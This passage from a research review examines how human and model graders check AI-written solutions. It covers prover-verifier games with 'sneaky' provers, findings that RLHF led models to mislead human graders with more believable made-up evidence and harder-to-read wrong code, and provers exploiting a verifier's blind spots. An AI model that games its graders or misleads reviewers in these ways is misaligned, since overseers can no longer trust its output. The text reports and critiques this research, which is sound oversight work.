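Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, nobody learned whether their verdicts were right, and a four-hour limit reduced fatigue. The choice of problems was less careful. The researchers dropped problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions, which probably left more accurate models with harder problems. That may explain part of the decline with correctness-only training. But it can't explain the improvement with the game, because the helpful model was also becoming more accurate and people still judged its work more accurately.

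The evidence on deceptive solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which Kirchner and colleagues take as a sign that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people. But the result comes from the pilot with ten people, which they call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected their verdicts, and fatigue alone could produce a decline. The main trial shows that people can check a model trained to help them, but their ability to resist one trained to fool them is close to untested.

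### The legibility tax

The game made the model less accurate than training for correctness alone did, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report a loss of 20 percentage points, with accuracy of about 60% after the game and 80% after correctness-only training. According to OpenAI's summary, the game kept half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training, which would put the original model at roughly 40%.

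Part of the legibility tax may arise because the model has to work out the answer in the same steps that it shows to the verifier, so it can't use a method that is effective but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. "Faithful" means only that the final answer stays the same, so the translator may invent a new argument for it.

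They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover no longer has to be correct every time. This is sensible because a model that makes mistakes can still write solutions that people can check.

| | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
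| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of one problem. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, but in the trials of different formats, those qualities were a poor guide to whether people found the errors.

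Kim and Lee offer another explanation for the tax, which is that the prover in their version of the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. If that was the main cause, letting the same model reason first might remove the tax without a translator. Their solver was also a small, old model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters), so the 35-point gap in their table may be a poor guide to the tax for a current model.

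The translator's treatment of wrong answers matters more to a grader. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to keep those answers too. Ideally, the translation would make the mistake easy to see, but Kim and Lee's reward only partly encourages this. The system writes four translations of each solution and compares their verifier scores. If the answer is wrong, a translation that scores below average loses 2 points, while one that scores above average loses one point per standard deviation above the average, which is at most about 1.7 with four translations. Even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore loses fewer points than an unconvincing one, so the reward favours translations that keep errors fairly plausible.

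### Training on human approval

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers. Developers often don't have these and rely on people's judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect these judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If people accept some wrong answers because they sound right, the training may reward answers for sounding right.

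*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and compared people's verdicts on the model's outputs before and after RLHF.

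They used two reward models for the stories. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
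|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptances, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People accepted more answers after RLHF, but the models were correct hardly more often. Wen and colleagues counted false acceptances only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in false acceptances can't be due to a change in which questions the model failed. People were still trying, since they used the full three minutes for both sets of stories and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

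People's comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. In a milder but no more encouraging result, Zhu and colleagues found that post-training leaves verifiability roughly flat when models are the raters.

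Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how the models in this study came to behave this way. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

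Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for stories with the general reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but left out part of the text again, the model learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real graders can't read everything. That is a fair point about graders, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the full text.

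Given the critique, the size of the effect is a poor estimate for ordinary RLHF, but nobody disputes that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human part of the study. A model that is right 72% of the time is more useful than one that guesses, but people might still accept most of its remaining errors.

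Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these misled people far less often when they were wrong. This result and Kirchner and colleagues' finding that correctness-only training makes solutions harder to judge can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared correctness training with training on an unreliable imitation of human approval, while Kirchner and colleagues compared it with the original model and continued training until the text became incoherent. Rewarding correctness could be better for graders than rewarding approval but worse than the prover-verifier game. Neither study compared the game with RLHF.

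### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

Kirchner and colleagues chose a small model as the verifier partly because it is cheaper than a person and partly because they could vary the gap between its ability and the prover's. They were surprised by how well the results carried over to people. Other work on these games also relies on machine verifiers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), for example, extends the framework to several new protocols and tests it on checking code, with neural networks in every role.

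This substitution works only if the same errors fool both the verifier and the person, so overall agreement between them is not enough. When Zhu and colleagues compared their model raters with the 19 students who judged competition mathematics, Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for answers with justifications. If chance agreement was about 50%, the models and students gave the same verdict about 75% of the time. But the models were right 84.8% of the time and the students 80.9%, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time even if their mistakes had been unrelated. The fact that both groups were usually right can explain most of the agreement, which is therefore little evidence that they miss the same errors.

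How the model judges also matters. Kappa was 0.07 when Zhu and colleagues' raters saw only the answer and had to respond at once, and 0.48 when they could reason first. A developer who picks the wrong setting could train a prover to suit a reader quite unlike any person.

Training makes this problem worse because the prover searches for the verifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's average accuracy can hide systematic weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, which a prover can exploit. A verifier that is right 95% of the time on ordinary solutions may be wrong nearly every time on solutions written to fool it. The sneaky role is meant to find such weaknesses, but it finds them in the verifier rather than in the human grader.

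Models and people also differ in how much they can read. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. Several of the models that scored best on it produced long, repetitive reasoning that often changed direction, typically around 4,000 tokens in length. A small model can process that much text in moments, but a person can't read it in 45 seconds. Roytburg and colleagues warn that reasoning a weak model can follow may not be legible to a person.

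Their measure predicted how well small models could judge solutions to mathematics problems. For graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the necessary facts. A person who knows the subject would have those facts but might have other difficulties.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring people directly. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, did this for models that describe images. Five people judged each claim about an image, with 20 seconds per claim. Most people notice when a model calls a cloudy sky clear, but few can tell from a photograph whether a boat is really wooden. During training, the researchers penalised a wrong answer more heavily if people had done badly on that question. The basic weight was

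w = 1 − a

where a is the share of people who judged the claim correctly. If four out of five did, the weight is 0.2, and if only one did, it is 0.8.

In three models, this raised accuracy on the questions with hard-to-spot errors by 6 to 10 percentage points more than the same training without the penalty. The method works mainly by steering the model away from errors that people would miss, and doesn't require clearer explanations. Avoiding such errors may be the safer aim when no wording would let a grader check the claim, as with the boat.

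Ten people then judged 100 incorrect descriptions from each version of one model, without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the original version's errors, and they caught a larger share of the newly trained version's errors in less time. Because every description was wrong, the test could not measure how often people would reject correct ones.

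## Do explanations that look complete get approved without checking?

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses this experiment as a human comparison for its tests of AI judges. Rubber-stamping means approving work without the checking that approval is supposed to certify, but people use the word for three different things, any of which could explain the missed errors. The physicians may not have read the drafts properly, they may have read them and found them convincing, or they may have trusted the AI because its drafts were usually fine.

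Making a justification clearer doesn't help a grader who doesn't read it. If a grader finds wrong answers convincing, they need something to test those answers against. A grader who trusts a reliable source may be using their time well.

### Inattention, persuasion and reasonable trust

A short reading time is the simplest evidence that a grader has not read a justification. A 250-word explanation takes about a minute to read, so a grader who approves it in ten seconds has skipped most of it. Clicks can also provide evidence, as in Kim and colleagues' trial, where most people never opened a source. A long time on the page is weaker evidence that the grader read the justification, because they may have been thinking about something else. A better test is to replace some justifications with text of the same length about a different problem. If the verdicts stay the same, the graders were not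 using the content.

People catch large errors more often than small ones, which also suggests that they are reading. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Overall, they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, meaning they could tell good ratings from bad ones, and a c of about 0.7, meaning they were reluctant to object.

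Testing whether a justification persuades people requires comparing them with people who see only the answer. If those who see the justification spend long enough to read it and then accept more wrong answers, it has probably misled them. This probably happened to the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who used their full three minutes and still accepted more wrong answers from the model trained on human approval.

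Trust is reasonable when checking would cost more than it saves. Checking pays if

q × h × L > t

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the time lost if the error gets through, and t is the time the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer can compare a draft with company accounts, one line at a time. Each lookup costs 3 minutes and a missed error costs 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes and catches everything, so it pays when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts are wrong. A single lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts in the paper's test, so by the same formula it pays once about 1.6% are wrong. If the drafts came from a model that is right 98% of the time, it would be worth looking up one line but not all nine.

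The reviewer in that test was a language model. It checked more when the researchers told it that more of the drafts were wrong, though not in the pattern their theory predicted. The same manipulation would also work as a test of human graders. Those whose trust is reasonable should check more when they learn that the model has become less reliable or that mistakes now have worse consequences, while those who approve everything out of habit will check no more than before.

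A grader who reasonably trusts a model can still mislead people who rely on the approval. If the model is right 98% of the time and the grader approves every answer without reading it, 98% of the approved answers are right, the same share as without a grader. That may be good enough, but the approval doesn't provide a second opinion.

### Persuasive but not informative?

Palod and colleagues' trial with high-school graduates had three conditions besides the two described earlier (the answer alone and the answer with an argument for it). One group saw the full reasoning trace, the raw text DeepSeek R1 produced before it answered. Another saw a summary of that trace, and a third saw arguments for and against the answer. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct verdict.

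A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations. For the one-sided version, its prompt included the answer and an instruction to explain why that answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Readers of these explanations were therefore unlikely to learn from them that an answer was wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
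| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Working out the acceptance of wrong answers from the published recall and accuracy instead gives 53%, 52%, 55%, 58% and 47%, because the paper's own tables differ by about a point.)

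In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. An informative explanation could produce that pattern. They conclude that both traces and one-sided explanations lead people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", but their figures don't support this for traces. The phrase "persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided explanation better, since that is the only condition in which people accepted more wrong answers than with the answer alone.

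The trial is too small to settle the question. Each percentage is based on 96 or 100 judgements, so its standard error is about 5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7 points. The trace and the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by slightly more than two standard errors, but no condition changed acceptance of wrong answers by much more than one standard error. The real uncertainty is larger than these standard errors, because each person made several judgements and four of the eight problems each person saw were the same for everyone.

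Palod and colleagues also say that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 21 points with either the two-sided explanation or the trace, compared with 6 points for the answer alone. Each improvement is about one and a half standard errors. If the two-sided explanation cuts false acceptances by 7 points, a trial would need roughly 750 judgements of wrong answers in each condition to detect the effect reliably. At four per person, that is nearly 190 people per condition instead of 25.

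The two-sided result may be real, since people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. This means the counterarguments did not simply make them suspicious of everything. However, Jain and colleagues found no significant effect when they showed fact-checkers two opposed sets of reasoning. The example that Palod and colleagues print also suggests a limit. The AI has evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes somebody could make, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in the solution. Such a list could accompany any answer. It helps only if the reader uses it to check the working, or if the objections to wrong answers are noticeably stronger than the objections to correct ones.

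After each verdict, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages allow a calculation of how these two groups behaved with the full trace:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Said the trace helped | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Said it did not help | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People who said the trace had helped accepted 84% of the wrong answers, and those who said it hadn't accepted 22%. A sense of understanding may have led people to accept wrong answers, but they were asked whether the trace helped after they gave their verdict, so the verdict may have influenced their response. Someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to say that its reasoning was helpful. The group who found the trace unhelpful also rejected nearly half of the correct answers, so some of them may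 have been rejecting whatever they couldn't follow.

Prior knowledge seems to have mattered too. People who said at the start that they knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 64% when they also saw the trace. The 64% may be as few as 7 judgements out of 11, so it is weak evidence for the worrying possibility that a long trace can make people doubt what they know.

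The trial can't show how many people read the explanations. If most had ignored them, the five groups should have behaved alike, but the rise in acceptance of correct answers suggests that the groups differed. People could have accepted more correct answers because they followed the argument or just because they saw that there was one. A sixth group, given explanations taken from other problems, would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

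### Sounding certain and writing at length

Justifications often include a statement of how sure the AI is. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested such statements on 68 people, who each looked up six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Half of the rationales contained a planted flaw, but all the answers appear to have been right. The flawed rationale about Miami first placed the city in California, then on the Atlantic, and concluded that it was not on the West Coast. Some rationales ended with a statement that the AI felt very certain about its thinking, and others with a statement that it was somewhat hesitant.

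| | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 86% |
| AI sounds certain | 96% |
| No statement of certainty | 91% |
| AI sounds hesitant | 84% |

Sun and colleagues attached these sentences to both sound and flawed rationales, so their presence was no guide to the quality of the reasoning. The sentences still changed acceptance by 12 points, compared with 8 points for the planted flaws. The experiment didn't test whether the first effect is really larger than the second, but a reader who was checking the reasoning should have ignored the sentences.

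The answer was right, so the 86% does not measure false acceptance. Anyone who knows where Miami is can accept the answer and ignore the confused reasoning about California. One participant said that they wouldn't trust an answer if they saw something wrong in one of its steps, but most decisions did not follow that rule. People may have missed the flaws or sensibly relied on their own knowledge. A grader who has to certify the reasoning as well as the answer could not approve a flawed explanation just because they knew the answer was right.

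Length can make an answer seem more reliable in the same way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answers were right. One set of experiments compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words), and answers with only a statement of certainty. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

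Longer explanations did not help people tell which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. The data favour no difference between the two, so the small drop is not evidence that length does harm. By the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78% in an earlier set of experiments, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

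This result seems to conflict with the gain from long reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' trial. One possible reason is that readers in that trial could check more of the text. A trace for an exam problem contains calculations, which a high-school graduate can partly follow. Most people in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked the specialist knowledge to answer the questions, so they could not check the facts in a longer explanation. The apparent gain from traces may also be due to chance.

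In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answers after seeing the AI's and agreed with it 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. For most of them, agreeing was reasonable rather than rubber-stamping, because they had no better basis for an answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. However, people who know less than an unreliable AI are poor graders of its answers.

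Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an AI that sounds sure only when its internal confidence is high, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match that confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those responses, but the researchers had chosen questions that spread the models' confidence widely, which makes confidence a more useful guide. Zhu and colleagues found that hedging the least confident answers barely helped, but their raters were language models. People in Sun and colleagues' study followed statements of certainty that meant nothing, so statements of certainty are safe only if something outside the model's prose determines them.

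Language models react to length differently when they do the checking. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), they caught at least 99% of planted errors regardless of how long the reasoning trace was, but longer traces led them to reject up to 21 percentage points more of the correct work. The models were always given the evidence against each faulty item, so the test was easier than most grading. Still, a developer who used models to test whether long explanations lead to approval without checking might conclude that they cause too much suspicion instead.

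### Equations that mean nothing

Even irrelevant content can impress a reader. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

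| Field of degree | People | Gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The average gain is modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the ratings were of general quality, which is vaguer than whether an answer is right. But the equation should have lowered the ratings, since it made no sense in context. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

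People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed, perhaps because they tried to work out what the equation meant. Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups. He also describes a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. In both cases the irrelevant material impressed readers who lacked the knowledge to test it. A grader also lacks that knowledge when an AI cites a theorem the grader does not know.

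Surface features affect marks at school as well. Examiners tend to give an essay a higher mark when the handwriting is neat, even if the words are identical. Longer essays also tend to get higher marks, but it is harder to say how much of that is bias because they often contain more. With human writers, neatness may be a rough sign of care. AI-written solutions are nearly all neat, whether they are right or wrong, so a grader who still treats neatness as a sign of care will be reassured by the wrong ones too.

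### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for objects in displays a little like airport X-rays missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had people look for a tool, such as a hammer or saw, among up to 18 pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They told people in advance how common the tools would be and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. The table shows the results for ten of the participants, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

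| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled as tools became rarer, but sensitivity, the ability to tell tools from toys, stayed the same. People became less willing to say that they had seen a tool, and false alarms fell as misses rose.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Usable data were also available for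 fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

Some of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff gave another ten people a key that reversed their previous response, and this group missed the tool 4%, 10% and 10% of the time at the three rates. Many of them had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent". They spent less than three seconds on each display on average, so mistaken keypresses should matter less for a grader who spends a minute on an answer.

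Inattention should matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If that holds for reading, a grader could look at every line of a justification and still, in effect, not have read it.

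Even experts who take their time can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammographers the same cancers to find in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press report on their study, the experts missed 12% when cancers were common and 30% in the clinic, where cancers are rare. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, so the evidence from medicine is mixed.

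The rarity of each kind of target may matter as well as the total number of targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a grader might keep catching common arithmetic slips but miss a kind of mistake that appears once in a thousand answers.

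### A model that is right 98% of the time

The 2% condition in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment corresponds to a model that is right 98% of the time. Such a model would get 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. A grader who missed 10% of these errors would let 2 through. A grader who missed 31% would let through about 6, three times as many, but would still catch most of the errors.

Written solutions are harder to judge than pictures of tools, so the same shift could do more damage. In Nguyen and colleagues' trial, students who read plain solutions caught 72% of the errors when half the solutions were wrong, with a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.11. If their threshold rose by about 0.8, as it did in the search for tools, and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch 42% of the errors. If 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the students would approve about 12 of those and flag about 55 correct answers.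 The error rate would fall from 2% of all the answers to 1.2% of the approved ones.

A rising threshold is not necessarily a failure, because someone who wants to be right as often as possible should flag less when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − q)/q × F/M] / d′

where q is the share of wrong answers, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a false acceptance. Take Grader B from the example of 100 justifications, whose d′ was 2.12. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the two mistakes cost the same, the best c is about 1.8, and at that threshold B catches only 22% of the errors. If a false acceptance costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the best c is 0, and B catches 86% of the errors while flagging 14% of the correct answers.

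A grader rewarded for the percentage of verdicts that are right therefore has a good reason to approve nearly everything. To an observer, this looks the same as carelessness. Approving nearly everything becomes a problem when the people who rely on the verdicts care far more about missed errors than the grader does.

No one yet knows whether rare errors have this effect on people who check written reasoning. In the trials of AI-written solutions that reported the share of wrong answers, that share was usually close to half and as high as 90%. Nobody seems to have varied it to measure how the number of errors people miss changes. The nearest evidence is from a simulated office job in which people handled 300 emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. But at that rate each person saw only about three attacks,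 and spotting a suspicious email is more like searching for a known target than following an argument.

Seeing few errors could also make graders flag too much rather than too little. In some categorization tasks, people broaden a category as its members become rare, so they start to include borderline cases. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened when people got no feedback, while feedback produced the usual rise in misses. In visual search, people's threshold for reporting a target also rose more when they got feedback after every trial. Graders of AI answers often never learn whether they were right. A grader who sees few real errors and gets no feedback might start flagging clumsy wording as an error.

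To isolate the effect of how rare errors are, an experimenter would have to put the same wrong solutions into batches with different error rates. Comparing a good model with a poor one would not be enough, because Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the good model's errors are probably harder to see as well as rarer. At an error rate of 2%, collecting 100 judgements of wrong answers takes 5,000 judgements in all, or about 83 hours of reading at a minute each.

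## What keeps a grader checking?

Approving an answer takes a moment, while checking it takes minutes and usually confirms that it was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues treat the decision to check as a trade-off between effort and reward (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's explanation or accept the answer. They will check if checking is easier than solving the problem and being right is worth the effort.

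By the earlier formula, a check pays when the time it takes, t, is less than the time it can be expected to save, q × h × L. If s is the time the grader would need to solve the problem, the trade-off adds a condition:

t < s and t < q × h × L

A clearer justification lowers t. The procedures around it can change the other terms, or show whether the grader is checking at all.

### Highlighted routes and written directions

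Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

| Change | Size of maze | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
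| Adding a highlighted route | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted route | 50 × 50 | Fewer |
| Giving written directions instead of a highlighted route | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | More |
| Colouring the route blue after it crosses a wall | 50 × 50 | None (15 people) |
| Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze | 50 × 50 | Fewer |

People could solve the smallest mazes easily, so being shown the route saved them little effort. In the largest mazes, following a highlighted line was much quicker than searching for the exit. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route, but readers had to trace it one move at a time, and they did no better than people given no explanation. A chain of thought may be more like the written directions than the highlighted line, because it can contain everything a grader needs and still take a long time to follow.

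The effect of the bonus shows that some people who accept wrong answers could have caught them. If the published estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 60%. Each person worked for both bonuses, which may have exaggerated the difference between their effects. Money won't help a grader who lacks the time or ability to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes this lack as a cause of over-reliance.

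In the last study, 76 people chose between a maze without an explanation, worth 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, worth fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These results fit the account, but the stakes were small, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

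These mazes were a favourable test for explanations because every wrong route contained a visible fault, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem may have no line that looks wrong. The account also failed to predict the result for medium mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help. It predicts the direction in which a change should influence people, but not how hard a problem must be before an explanation makes a difference.

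### Explanations and search results

Reading an explanation is often quicker than looking at the evidence, but someone reading it may not be checking anything. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people each judge 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw only the claims, and four groups of the same size had different kinds of help. The help drew on search results, which were ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote from those paragraphs.

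| | All claims | AI's explanation right | AI's explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Search results | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Search results and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

(The percentages are correct verdicts. The middle columns sort the claims by whether the AI's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict, including for groups that did not see it. The two approximate figures are calculated from those columns.)

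Explanations saved a minute and a half per claim, with about the same overall accuracy. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones.

Without the Wikipedia paragraphs, these readers could mainly check whether the explanation was consistent. In 41% of the cases where people rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. In one of these cases, the AI said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

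The group with both kinds of help could check the explanation against the paragraphs, and their reading times suggest that they did. When the explanation was wrong, they were still right less often than the search group (43% vs. 54%). With 16 people per group, that gap could be due to chance. But Jain and colleagues also found that an AI's verdict could cancel the benefit of quotations, and the effort of checking can't explain this if people have already done the reading.

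Showing readers explanations both for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the one-sided explanation was right. The two-sided explanations did not clearly beat search results in either case. GPT-3.5 could write a good argument for the wrong side, sometimes by inventing a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5 repeated this in its argument for the claim but correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against, so a reader without the source had to guess which to believe. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations did not cause a similar drop in accuracy, but both trials were small.

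By Si and colleagues' figures, people judge claims more accurately overall with one-sided explanations than with search results whenever fewer than about 30% of the explanations are wrong. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims in their study, and current models should be wrong less often. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose explanations, even though people with search results caught more of the AI's errors.

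### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

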